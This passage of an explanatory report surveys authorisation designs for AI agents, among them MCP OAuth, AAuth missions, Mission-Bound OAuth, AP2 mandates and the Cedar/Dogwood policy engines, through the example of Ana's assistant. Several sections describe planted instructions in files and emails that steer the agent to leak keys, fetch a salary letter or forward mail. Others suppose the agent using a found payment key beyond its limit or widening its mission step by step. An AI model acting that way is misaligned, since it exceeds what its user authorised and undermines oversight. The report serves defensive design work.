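The language model must never have access to these credentials or any others the agent needs for its tools. The model writes a tool call, and the program around it then adds the credential. If a line in one of Ana's folders contains an instruction to reveal the assistant's key, the model cannot comply because it does not have the key. This separation does not stop the model from writing a harmful tool call, and the program will attach a valid credential to that call too.

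The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) has adopted the draft, and by September 2026 a version under the group's own name had replaced it. Adoption means the group is working on the document, which is still a proposal. Minutes of the group's July meeting record broad support but some objections. One participant thought the draft conflated definitions, and another asked whether the group could separate agents from workloads. A third doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether something with only a client identifier and a secret would count.

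That objection matters outside the meeting too, because a workload's identity shows which process is running, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its model, its instructions and whatever it has read. Ana's employer could switch the assistant to another model without changing its identifier. A company may choose to include these details in the evidence it checks, but AIMS does not require it.

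### Agents that a service has never seen before

AIMS works most easily when one organisation runs both the agent and the authorisation server. If a platform hosts thousands of agents, an outside company's administrator might have to register each one before it can obtain a token. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell and four co-authors, 2026) proposes a way around this. The draft, in its second revision dated 2 November 2026, has editors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity.

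The platform runs an identity provider, and the outside company configures its authorisation server once to trust that provider. When an agent needs access, the provider signs a statement that identifies the agent, and the agent exchanges this statement for an access token. The authorisation server does not reject an agent merely because it is new, but it applies its own policy to decide what the agent may do. The platform never reuses an agent's identifier, so a new agent cannot inherit permissions that the company gave to an old one.

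The reviewing company could use this to recognise Ana's assistant on first contact, including which platform hosts it and which agent it is. The company would not learn that the assistant acts for Ana, because the draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf and leaves delegation from a user to other mechanisms that could work alongside it. The company would also depend heavily on the platform, since a careless identity provider could vouch for any agent it hosts. The editors call the draft early and exploratory, and say it does not describe a product that anyone has shipped or committed to.

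*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the link between the person and the agent. It adds two credentials to the user's ID token from OpenID Connect. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can include its capabilities and limits. A delegation token refers to both ID tokens and sets out what the user has authorised the agent to do. In Ana's case, the reviewing company could check that Ana exists, that the assistant is the agent described, and that she delegated this task to it.

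An ordinary access token can already identify Ana through its `sub` claim and the assistant through its `client_id` claim. South and colleagues add a description of the agent that other parties can read and an explicit record of the delegation. Signing the description does not make it true, so it is only as reliable as whoever vouches for it.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

MCP uses the authorisation code flow. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional in the version of 28 July 2026. Servers that agents reach over the web should follow the specification's rules if they support authorisation. Servers that run on the same machine as the agent and exchange text with it directly should take their credentials from the local environment.

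Suppose Ana's file store is an MCP server on the web. The assistant's first request has no token, so the store refuses it. The refusal gives the location of a document that identifies the store's authorisation server. It should also list the scopes the request needs. The assistant's program looks up the authorisation server and identifies itself, preferably with a web address as its client_id. The authorisation server can fetch a description of the application from that address, so nobody has to register the application beforehand. The program then starts the code flow and includes the file store's address to show where it will use the token.

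The store must check that each token it receives was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other. This protects Ana if the assistant also connects to a malicious tool server, which could otherwise take the token it receives and use it at the file store. But according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) security requirements, tying a token to one destination works only when the authorisation server supports it. If the authorisation server ignores the address, the file store must either refuse the token or accept it and be open to the attack.

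Another rule protects clients that use several authorisation servers, because a dishonest server could trick the assistant into sending it a code issued by an honest one. Before opening the browser, the assistant's program must record which server should reply. If the reply includes the issuer's name, the program checks that it exactly matches the recorded name and stops if it doesn't. Servers do not yet have to include the name. If it is missing and the server had not announced that it would include it, the program proceeds without the check. The specification's maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version.

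The rules on scopes pull in different directions. Clients should request only what they need. But if the store's first refusal lists no scopes, the assistant's program requests every scope that the store advertises. MCP intends that list to be a minimal set, which depends on the store's developers keeping it short. Later, if the assistant tries something its token does not cover, the store returns an error with the missing scopes, and the program asks for a new token. Let R be the scopes it has requested so far and C those in the error message. It requests

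R′ = R ∪ C.

If Ana's assistant needs to save one draft, it adds permission to write and keeps permission to read, so it doesn't have to keep asking for the same scopes. Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* presents this as support for long-running tasks that need more privileges along the way. But because permissions are only added, the assistant keeps its permission to write after it has saved the draft, contrary to the advice that an agent's permissions should follow the current step of its task.

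The core rules also leave out some of OAuth's stronger tools. Clients send bearer tokens, and the standards listed as the basis for MCP authorisation include neither RAR nor DPoP, although optional extensions can add other mechanisms. A payment service that follows only the core rules would have to record and enforce Ana's 200-euro limit itself. Agent identity is also unfinished, and *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published three weeks after the July version, lists it among the priorities for coming releases.

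### NIST's position and actual use

In its August 2026 post, NIST says existing identity standards should be the foundation for agents, although they will need to evolve. It considers short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens for a single audience possible today, but warns that moving from API keys to a modern protocol does not automatically narrow access, because companies can carry over their old, broad roles. In September, NIST finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

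Some agents don't use tokens. People often run an agent on their own computer under their own user account because this is convenient. The agent then has the same access as the user, and the computer records its actions as the user's. NIST recommends confining such agents, for example in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can access.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025*, published by the security company Astrix in October 2025, examined more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers and found that 53% still relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth. IAMDevBox later cited these figures as a reason for adopting AIMS.

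These figures count software projects, so an abandoned experiment has the same weight as a server with a million users. Many open-source servers run locally, where, under MCP's rules, developers should take credentials from the environment, and a static key stored there is allowed. The study also predates the July 2026 version of MCP. But according to the Agentic AI Foundation, earlier versions already had the core OAuth features, so many developers had chosen static keys even though MCP offered an alternative.

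Use of MCP has meanwhile grown quickly. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main MCP software kits. Automated systems make many of the downloads of this kind of software, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people use MCP. It also doesn't show how many servers check a token.

### What a valid token leaves unproved

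Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the identity layer now forming on the web will show who is making a request but not whether to grant it. An access token carries a permission as well as an identity. But even after the file store has verified every claim in the assistant's token and confirmed that the assistant holds the right key, it still does not know why the assistant is asking. If a planted line tells the assistant to fetch Ana's salary letter, the program attaches the same token that it uses for the approved folders. The request passes the store's checks because the assistant is genuine, it acts for Ana, and "files:read" covers the letter.

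The token shows that someone completed the login and consent steps in Ana's name, but it doesn't prove that she made a decision. She may have clicked without reading. An assistant that has her password and can operate a browser could also complete both steps itself, and the resulting token would look no different. A passkey that requires her fingerprint makes this harder, but she could still approve the request without reading it.

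The limits in a token also apply only to requests that use it. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential. If one of Ana's folders contains a colleague's payment key, the assistant might use that key to buy a more expensive review. The payment service would accept the key as valid and would not check the 200-euro limit in the assistant's own token.

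Finally, a token rarely identifies the job that Ana gave the assistant. Kasselman and colleagues point out that an access token typically works for many transactions and so allows more than any one of them needs. Until the token it got for Ana's report expires, the assistant could also use it to collect material for an unrelated task, and the file store would have no grounds to refuse. Their draft does not cover how to translate the user's task into the permissions it requires, and assumes that someone has already done this.

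## Declared purposes: missions, mandates and operation proposals

A token rarely identifies the job it serves, so several recent proposals attach a description of the job to the request. A declared purpose is a reason or task stated with a request so that others can check it. If Ana's assistant asks the payment service for 180 euros and adds "to buy a review of Ana's report", those words are a declared purpose.

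An intention is what the assistant is actually trying to do. Nobody can observe it directly, and it may differ from what the assistant declares. A scope sets limits, such as a maximum of 200 euros, that apply whatever the reason for a payment. An instruction tells the assistant what to do. Ana's original sentence is an instruction, and it becomes a declared purpose only when someone presents it, or a version of it, to a system that has to decide on a request.

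### Purposes attached to data

The idea is older than AI agents. Byun, Bertino and Li proposed purpose-based access control in 2005 to protect personal data in databases. They arrange an organisation's purposes in a tree, with broad purposes such as marketing above narrower ones such as marketing by email. Each piece of data carries a set of allowed purposes, A, and a set of prohibited purposes, P. Anyone who wants the data states a purpose, p, and the system grants access only if

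p ∈ A↓ and p ∉ P↕.

A↓ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree. P↕ contains the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them. Suppose reporting is an allowed purpose for a customer file, but reporting to clients is prohibited. A request for internal reporting passes, but a request for reporting in general fails because it would include the prohibited use.

The rule needs no judgement because it only compares labels, but someone has to label the request. Byun and colleagues have users state their purpose, and the system checks whether their role allows them to claim it. An analyst who may claim "internal reporting" can therefore claim it even when looking up a neighbour for personal reasons.

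Someone also has to write the tree in advance. A hospital or a shop can do this because its uses of data change slowly. Ana's task is new and tomorrow's will be different, so the proposals for agents describe each task separately.

### Missions in AAuth

Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, proposes a new protocol for agents instead of an extension to OAuth. Version 11, dated 25 September 2026, is an individual Internet-Draft, which means that no IETF working group has adopted it. Hardt calls the declared purpose a mission and makes it optional. It is kept on a person server, a service that represents the user and that the user chooses, although in Ana's case her employer would probably run it. The messages for her task would run as follows:

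1. The assistant sends the person server a signed proposal. It describes the task in ordinary language and may list the tools and services that the assistant expects to use.
2. The person server shows Ana the proposal. She can question the assistant through the server, and either she or the server can change the text.
3. Ana approves. The server writes a mission record with the assistant's identifier, the time of approval and the final description. It may add an expiry time and the approved tools and services.
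4. The server returns the record and its hash to the assistant. It also issues a person token for each approved service. This token identifies Ana and contains the hash, but the server grants no permission with it.
5. The assistant presents the person token to the payment service. The service replies with a signed statement of the access required, and copies the hash into it.
6. The assistant takes both to the person server and may add a justification. The server compares the request with the mission and with earlier requests, and can ask Ana.
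7. If the request succeeds, the assistant receives an auth token that it can use at the payment service.

Let m be the exact bytes of the mission record. Its identifier is

h = SHA-256(m).

Changing "200 euros" to "2,000 euros" in the record would produce a different h. Hardt chose a hash over an arbitrary reference number so that the person server cannot later attach Ana's approval to another text. Anyone who has the record can check that it matches h, but the payment service sees only h and the name of the person server. Hardt argues that sharing the text with services would expose private information and suggest that they can enforce it, which they cannot do because they lack the context to interpret it.

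The person server also logs the assistant's requests and justifications, the decisions on them, any questions and answers, and the reports the assistant sends after acting. The log is less complete for actions on the assistant's own machine, because these may appear only if the assistant reports them.

The list of approved tools has the same weakness. In Hardt's example, an agent planning a holiday in Japan asks for tools to search the web and to book flights and hotels, but the approved record lists only searching and reading. The protocol doesn't stop the agent from using a booking tool on its own machine. Hardt acknowledges that the auth token is the only hard control in AAuth and that it covers only remote services. For local actions, people have to rely on the company that provides the agent. The list of approved services is not a limit either, since the agent may ask to use others later.

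Tasks also change. If the reviewing company turns out to be closed and the assistant finds another, the assistant sends the person server an update. The original record and its hash stay the same, but the mission now consists of that record plus all accepted updates. Hardt warns that an agent could propose a modest mission and then widen it in steps small enough for the person to approve without much thought. The person server should therefore show the accumulated changes each time it asks the person to approve a new one. Hardt assumes here that the person accepts every update, but the rules also allow the person server to accept one on its own.

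### A task record inside OAuth

The initial draft of *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, July 2026) adds a lasting task record, also called a mission, to OAuth. In the earlier *Mission Architecture on AAuth*, McGuinness presented this approach as an incremental path for companies that already use OAuth, and asked whether AAuth could be the fresh start.

McGuinness ties every token to one record of the task that the user approved:

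1. The assistant's program sends a structured description of the task straight to the authorisation server, so that it does not pass through Ana's browser. It must include a goal in ordinary language, the services involved and an expiry time. It may also propose exact permissions.
2. The authorisation server derives a list of permissions in the format of Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), within the limits of company policy.
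3. Ana logs in, sees the list and consents to it. The goal appears beside it as context.
4. The server computes one hash of the task description and another of the permissions, and stores both in the mission record.
5. Each access token contains the permissions, or a narrower subset, together with the hash of the full list.
6. Before it issues or renews a token, the server checks that the mission is still active.

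In AAuth, Ana approves a text, but McGuinness requires her to approve the permissions that the server derives from the stated goal, because nothing guarantees that it derives them faithfully. A consent page that shows only the goal does not conform.

The task description has two optional fields for disclosure and audit: "purpose" and a list of success criteria. The server must not use the purpose to derive, widen or withhold permissions, but the goal may influence which permissions the server derives.

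Both hashes have the form

hash = SHA-256(canon(kind, issuer, object)),

where canon puts the data into a standard order and format so that everyone hashes the same bytes. The kind indicates whether the object is the task description or the list of permissions, so nobody can pass one off as the other. The issuer ties the hash to one authorisation server. A service that receives only some of the permissions cannot recompute the hash, and can only record it for an auditor who has the full list.

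Step 2 involves the most interpretation. If the assistant proposes exact permissions, the server may only narrow them, and the same proposal under the same policy version must always produce the same list. If the server starts from free text, perhaps with a language model's help, it cannot guarantee this. McGuinness recommends that such a server disclose the fact and keep its inputs for review. McGuinness's *Open-World OAuth Still Needs Mission Shaping* describes turning an approved task into properly limited requests as harder than getting agents and unfamiliar services to find and trust each other.

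### Ana's 200-euro review under Mission-Bound OAuth

For the purchase and the final message, the authorisation server might derive the permissions below. The two folders would have their own entries.

```json
[
  {
    "type": "mission_resource_access",
    "resource": "https://pay.example",
    "actions": ["payments.create"],
    "constraints": {
      "payee": "reviewing-company",
      "max_amount": {
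        "amount": "200.00",
        "currency": "EUR"
      }
    }
  },
  {
    "type": "mission_resource_access",
    "resource": "https://mail.example",
    "actions": ["messages.send"],
    "constraints": {
      "recipient_domain": "client.example"
    }
  }
]
```

McGuinness defines "max_amount" as a ceiling on each action, so it does not enforce Ana's overall spending limit, and two 120-euro orders would still pass. A mission can also limit how many times the server issues tokens, but this does not help because the assistant can use one token for several payments.

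McGuinness leaves cumulative budgets, and the metering needed to enforce them, to an experimental companion draft. Without that draft, the payment service would have to keep its own running total, as it would with plain RAR. If it doesn't, Ana's budget exists only as a sentence in the task description, which she may have read on the consent page and assumed was binding. McGuinness forbids companies from giving the impression on that page that they enforce a limit when they do not.

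The draft's shared constraints do not include "payee", so Ana's employer would have to define it. A payment service that supports missions must refuse the payment if it cannot interpret the constraint. An older service that processes only scopes would ignore both the constraint and the 200-euro ceiling. "recipient_domain" is a shared constraint, but it allows any recipient at the client's company, so the assistant could still send the report to the wrong person there.

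Under AAuth, by contrast, the mission for the purchase can include the words "at most 200 euros in total", and when the assistant requests access for the second order, the person server's log already contains the first. Whoever decides on the request can add up the two amounts if the requests include them. But this works only if the assistant must return to the person server for each order. An auth token in one of Hardt's examples lasts an hour, and if such a token covered payments in general, the assistant could place both orders without asking again. A companion draft provides for grants that cover a single call, which would close this gap.

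### Operation proposals

In *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), the agent declares specific operations instead of a whole task. It turns the user's request into a structured proposal that omits the user's original words, and sends it as a JSON Web Token. A second token then represents confirmed authorisation for a specific operation. For Ana, the proposal might be to pay the reviewing company 180 euros for one review.

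Leaving out her words prevents any private remarks in them from spreading, but it also prevents the authorisation server from comparing the proposal with her request. If the assistant misread "at most 200 euros in total" as 200 euros per review, it could send a well-formed proposal for a second purchase, and only someone who knew her request would notice the mistake.

The March 2026 version of this draft was due to expire on 17 September. In July, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) described how to combine OAuth extensions, including ones for policies, evidence of consent and delegation across several agents.

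### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, covers purchases only. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. The first version, 0.1, has three kinds:

- A cart mandate covers a purchase that the user approves in person. The seller signs a cart with the exact items and price, and the user signs to accept it.
- An intent mandate covers a purchase that the agent makes while the user is away. The user signs conditions in advance, such as a price limit and an expiry time. The mandate also includes the agent's own account, in ordinary language, of what the user asked for.
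- A payment mandate tells the payment network and the bank that an agent was involved, and whether the user was present.

If the reviewing company offers a review for 180 euros, a cart mandate would tie Ana's signature to that review at that price. This leaves almost nothing to interpret, but Ana has to be available when the offer arrives. With an intent mandate, she doesn't have to be available, but someone has to decide whether a later offer fits the conditions. Checking Ana's total would again require a running count, which a seller that sees only its own orders cannot keep.

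A signed mandate is useful evidence in a dispute because the seller can show which purchase or conditions the user's key signed. The signature does not show that the review was any good or that buying it helped the report.

### What an approved purpose proves

Suppose the payment service receives a request that contains a mission hash, and all the signatures are valid. If the service trusts the person server, it can conclude that the person server approved a mission and that the request refers to that mission. McGuinness calls this correlation and distinguishes it from containment, which means that the request falls within what the mission allows.

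In a critique of an early version of AAuth, McGuinness argues that the protocol provides correlation but not containment, because each system interprets the mission in its own way. OAuth has this problem with scopes, since two authorisation servers can give the same scope different meanings and both comply with the standard. A mission written in ordinary language leaves even more room for disagreement. Hardt has since revised AAuth several times, but the mission is still a text that only the person server evaluates.

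Suppose the assistant follows the planted line and requests access to Ana's salary letter, with the justification "needed for the staff costs in the report". The mission is genuine and active, and the hash is correct. The file store cannot detect that anything is wrong, because it cannot read the mission. The person server can read it and might refuse the request.

But the assistant wrote the justification, and Hardt points out that an agent "gains from being believed". Hardt requires the person server to show which statements come from the agent and which from the service. The server must not rely on the agent's words alone if the service has described the same operation. How much this helps depends on how the service describes the operation. Ana learns little if the file store describes the request as "read file 4471".

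Mission-Bound OAuth handles this case better, provided that the file store enforces the full permissions. The permissions cover two folders, so the store denies access to a letter kept anywhere else, whatever the justification. But McGuinness explicitly leaves out whether a permitted action serves the task, so the two-line review for 200 euros would still be within the mission.

McGuinness's *What Runtime Enforcement Adds* describes an optional layer that requires the mission as an input whenever an agent takes a consequential action. The service's current policy still determines the final decision. This layer can check the details of each call at the moment of use, but it still checks whether the agent is permitted to act. McGuinness treats comparing an agent's stated reasoning with its mission as a separate problem, outside both proposals.

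### Judging actions against ordinary language

Someone still has to decide whether an action fits a mission such as "draft a report from two folders and have it reviewed". If the person server uses a language model to decide, the decision depends on interpreting text, which permission checks were supposed to avoid.

Hardt replies that some decisions need this kind of judgement. In AAuth, ordinary policy engines apply fixed rules to questions such as whether an agent has permission to read data. The person server handles questions that depend on context, such as whether a 10,000-dollar flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. The August version of Hardt's draft describes these as decisions that "cannot be reduced to predefined machine-evaluable rules".

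Hardt also argues that earlier attempts to write such rules across organisations did not scale. RAR requires each client and service to agree on the types and fields they use, which works for one service but not for every combination of services. User-Managed Access, an earlier standard for sharing data between parties, stalled because organisations could not agree on what permissions meant.

This is a good answer for parts of Ana's task. She did not say whether the reviewing agent may see the source figures, and it would be hard to write a rule in advance for every such question. But rules work well for her other limits, which are two folders, a sum of money and one recipient. Ordinary language can even make a limit less clear. The budget in Hardt's holiday example is "around $5k", and people could reasonably disagree about whether $5,400 fits.

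Judging a request against a mission is easier than working out an agent's aims, because the approved text is fixed and the assistant does not make the decision. A mistaken approval still leaves some other limits in place, because Hardt treats the mission as an additional restriction and expects services to keep enforcing their own policies.

The weak point is the material the assistant supplies. Anthropic's automatic checker never receives the agent's explanations, whereas AAuth passes them on with a label. A label may be enough for a careful person, but Hardt also allows an AI agent to decide in the person's place, and expects this to become more common as AI improves. A line planted in a file could then influence the assistant's justification, and through it the model that judges the request. The same line could also reach the mission if the assistant proposes an update after reading the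 file. AAuth standardises the information the decision-maker receives but not how it decides, so two person servers may differ greatly in how well they resist such manipulation.

Mission-Bound OAuth also requires interpretation, but most of it happens when the authorisation server derives the permissions. This can happen before the assistant has read any untrusted text, and Ana sees the result in a form that services can enforce. The disadvantage is that someone has to foresee what the task will need. For open-ended tasks, McGuinness suggests limiting the kind of object instead of listing each one. For example, an agent reconciling a customer's accounts could have access only to that customer's invoices, with a limit on amounts and write permission only for named actions. If the task turns out to need more, the user has to approve a new mission.

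AAuth may move some way in this direction through a companion draft called Rich Resource Requests (R3), which lets services describe their operations in a structured vocabulary. The person server can then compare the mission with a precise operation instead of a vague scope. McGuinness considers this an improvement, but notes that each person server would still interpret the mission independently.

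### What each proposal leaves to people, models and rules

The proposals differ most in who interprets the task and when.

| Proposal | Left to a person | Left to a model | Left to a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-based access control | Labelling the data and deciding which roles may claim which purposes | Nothing | Comparing the stated purpose with the allowed and prohibited ones |
| AAuth missions | Approving the mission and deciding on requests that the person server refers to them | Writing the proposal and justifications; sometimes judging requests | Checking signatures, hashes, expiry times and each service's own limits |
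| Mission-Bound OAuth | Approving the derived permissions | Sometimes describing the task or helping to derive permissions | Keeping each token within the approved permissions and checking calls against its limits |
| Agent Operation Authorization | Checking that the proposal matches the request | Turning the request into proposed operations | Checking the token for the authorised operation |
| AP2 mandates, version 0.1 | Signing an exact cart, or conditions in advance | Finding the offer and describing what the user wants | Checking signatures, prices and expiry times |

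A payment service could enforce Ana's 200-euro limit on total spending with a rule. Ana would decide whether the reviewer may see the source figures, or a model could decide for her if she has allowed that. A mission text is useful for that kind of decision, but it is a poor place to keep the only copy of a spending limit.

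## Policy engines and where their rules come from

Enforcing Ana's 200-euro limit requires checking each payment against it, which takes two components. A policy enforcement point intercepts the payment request and queries the policy engine, which returns permit or deny. The enforcement point then allows or blocks the payment accordingly. Standards documents often call the engine a policy decision point.

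Ana's employer might put the enforcement point in a gateway between the assistant and its tools. When the assistant tries to pay 150 euros, the gateway holds the call and sends a description of it to the engine. Depending on the engine's decision, the gateway then forwards the call or returns an error. The gateway doesn't need to contain the rules, so the employer can change a rule in one place and several gateways can share an engine. But the engine's only information about the payment is what the gateway sends, and its refusal has no effect unless the gateway enforces it.

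### A request and its answer in AuthZEN

AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, has standardised the messages between the two components, so that a company can combine a gateway from one vendor with an engine from another. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, describe a request in four parts: the subject, the action, the resource and an optional context. For Ana's payment, the gateway could send this:

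```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "ana-4821" },
  "action": { "name": "create_payment" },
  "resource": { "type": "payee", "id": "reviewing-company" },
  "context": {
    "agent": "report-assistant",
    "amount": 150,
    "currency": "EUR"
  }
}
```

The subject is the person or machine whose access is in question. The context holds anything else the rules may need, such as the time of day or, here, the agent and the amount. Many engines store no information about users or payments, so the gateway must supply every fact a rule depends on.

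The shortest valid answer is:

```json
{ "decision": true }
```

If the decision is false, the gateway must block the call. The engine can add context to its answer, such as a reason or a request for a stronger login. If a permit includes information that the gateway cannot interpret, the gateway may, but need not, treat the permit as a refusal. It might therefore allow a call without enforcing a condition that the engine attached to the permit.

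The OpenID Foundation's members approved the Authorization API 1.0 specification in January 2026, and it is "not subject to further revision" (*Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026). It covers only the exchange of messages. Olivier, who co-chairs the working group, points out that it is not a policy language and doesn't prescribe where an engine gets its information. A separate draft profile deals with requests that need a person's approval.

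### How COAZ maps a tool call

An MCP tool call has a different form. It consists of a tool's name, arguments written by the model, and an access token that the program around the model attaches. COAZ, short for "Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN", is a draft way to specify which part of the call supplies each part of the AuthZEN request. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, published a first draft in February. On 31 July, Tulshibagwale and Olivier's *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (2026) announced two newer drafts with a different notation, in which the payment tool could publish this mapping:

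```json
{
  "evaluation": {
    "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "$token.sub" },
    "action": { "name": "$tool.name" },
    "resource": { "type": "payee", "id": "$params.payee" },
    "context": {
      "agent": "$token.?client_id",
      "amount": "$params.amount",
      "currency": "$params.currency"
    }
  }
}
```

When the assistant calls `create_payment` for 150 euros, the gateway fills in the mapping and produces the request shown earlier. The gateway takes Ana's identity and the assistant's from the token, which the model cannot alter. The payee and the amount come from the model's arguments, which may be wrong or the result of an attack, so the rules have to limit these values.

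The mapping also determines which differences the rules can take into account. If the tool's developer leaves the amount out of the mapping, the engine cannot distinguish a payment of 150 euros from one of 250.

In the February draft, either a gateway or the tool server queries the engine. The assistant's program may also query it in advance, to avoid making a call that will fail, but the server can still run its own check because the program may be untrusted. Some calls need more than one permission. Copying a file, for example, requires permission to read the original and to write to the destination. The mapping lists both, and the engine returns a separate answer for each.

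### Two payments under Cedar

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing access rules. Cedar describes a request in the same four parts but calls the subject the principal. A limit of 200 euros per payment could look like this, with the tool's arguments under `context.input`:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"create_payment",
  resource
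)
when {
  context.input.payee == "reviewing-company" &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Cedar denies a request unless a rule permits it, a forbid rule overrides any permit, and the order of the rules makes no difference. The decision is therefore

allow = (at least one permit rule matches) and (no forbid rule matches).

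A payment of 150 euros matches the permit rule, and there is no forbid rule, so the engine allows it. A payment of 250 euros fails the condition. No other rule permits it, so the engine denies it by default.

Suppose the finance department then adds a rule that permits payments of up to 1,000 euros to any approved supplier, and the reviewing company is one. The 250-euro payment matches the new rule and goes through, although nobody has touched Ana's limit. To make the limit hold whatever else is permitted, someone has to write it as a forbid rule:

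```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"create_payment",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount > 200 };
```

| Rules in force | 150 euros | 250 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Permit up to 200 | Allow | Deny, because no rule permits it |
| Permit up to 200; permit up to 1,000 | Allow | Allow |
| Permit up to 200; permit up to 1,000; forbid above 200 | Allow | Deny, because a forbid rule matches |

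As written, the forbid rule would stop everyone in the company from paying more than 200 euros. The employer would have to restrict it to Ana's task, which works only if the request identifies the task.

Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, which lets software analyse the rules mathematically. One tool compares two versions of a set of rules and reports what has changed. In AWS's example, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited editions. An administrator changes the exception so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now goes through, even though the longer condition looks stricter.

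Because Cedar looks at one request at a time, two payments of 120 euros would still pass.

Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, is a common alternative to Cedar. It is more general, and the person writing the rules decides what happens when no rule matches or when two rules conflict. Other engines base decisions on relationships, such as who owns a folder.

### AgentCore Policy and Dogwood

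AWS sells a gateway and policy engine as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the engine's general release on 3 March. A company attaches its Cedar rules to the gateway, which then blocks every tool call the rules don't permit. When an agent requests a list of the tools it can use, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always refuse. Under Ana's rules, the assistant's list would include the payment tool, because some payments are allowed, but not a tool for closing accounts.

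AWS later added Dogwood, a language whose rules can also refer to what the agent has already done. Every valid Cedar rule is a valid Dogwood rule. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a rule that permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour. A similar rule could cover the final step of Ana's task:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"send_report",
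  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"request_approval"::response{
      input.document: context.input.document,
      input.recipient: context.input.recipient,
      output.approved: true
    }
};
```

Here the `request_approval` tool asks Ana for approval and returns her answer. The engine searches the past hour for a response from that tool with `approved` set to true and the same document and recipient as the current call.

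Dogwood rules can also count calls and add up amounts, but only within the current session and over at most the past 24 hours. The caller supplies the session's identifier. If the assistant's program starts a new session before the second 120-euro order, the total counted against Ana's budget starts again from zero.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on conditions about past events. AWS gives this as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language. Dogwood's open-source interpreter is only for testing, but AgentCore supports the language in production.

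### Rules written by hand

An administrator who writes the policy engine's rules by hand can review and test them before any agent runs. Handwritten rules suit limits that apply to every task, such as a ban on sending payroll files outside the company.

Rules for particular tasks are harder to write because the administrator doesn't yet know what Ana will ask. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, tested two fixed sets of rules with an agent that managed files and email. One set refused every action that changed anything, and the agent completed none of its 20 tasks. The other allowed everything except deletion. The agent then completed an average of 12.2 tasks, but the rules did not stop it from forwarding emails when a planted message told it to.

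Even a sensible list of permitted values can block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ*, a July 2026 evaluation of an authorisation gateway, used a list of approved payees, and the gateway refused a genuine first payment to a new payee. Ana's assistant would have the same problem if the reviewing company were not yet on her employer's list.

### Rules translated from ordinary language

Many companies already have written policies for their staff. AWS offers a tool that uses a language model to translate such documents into Cedar or Dogwood. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes four steps:

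1. The tool splits the document into single rules. "Refunds only during business hours and only up to $2,500" becomes two requirements.
2. It sets aside rules that Dogwood cannot express.
3. The model translates the rest, using the names of the agent's actual tools and arguments.
4. A compiler checks that each translation is well formed and that every name in it exists. If not, the model tries again with the error message.

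For Cedar, the tool also runs mathematical checks that detect rules that have impossible conditions or permit everything. AWS reports that this significantly improves accuracy but gives no figure.

The tool sets aside rules that this kind of engine cannot enforce. "Act in the customer's best financial interest" doesn't name an action to permit or deny. "Redact Social Security numbers" would require the engine to change a call, but it can only allow or refuse one. The engine also can't enforce a daily limit across all of a customer's sessions, because it has access to only one session at a time.

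AWS warns about sentences like Ana's "at most 200 euros in total", which does not specify whether a failed payment counts, or whether the limit covers this task, this supplier or everything Ana buys. The tool has to apply one interpretation, and each interpretation produces a valid rule. AWS returns each rule next to its source sentence so that a person can compare them.

### Rules that a model derives from the task

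Researchers have also built systems that write new rules for each task. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, a language model receives the user's request and some information that the developer has marked as trusted, such as file names and email addresses, but it does not receive the contents of files or messages. The model writes conditions for each tool, with a reason in plain language, and ordinary software then checks every action against those conditions.

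For example, if a user named Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, Conseca lets the agent send email only from her account, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting emails because the task does not require it.

Keeping untrusted text away from this model limits what it can predict. If Alice asks the agent to "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", Conseca cannot determine which actions to allow, because it has no access to the email's text. The separation also depends on the developer's judgement about what to trust. The prototype treats file names as trusted, so an attacker who can get a file saved under a chosen name could still pass text to the model.

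Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the rules change as the agent learns more:

1. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. After a tool call that may bring relevant information, the model proposes a new policy. At this point it can see untrusted text.
3. A solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can be true, compares the two policies.
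4. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

If A(P) is the set of tool calls that a policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect without approval only if

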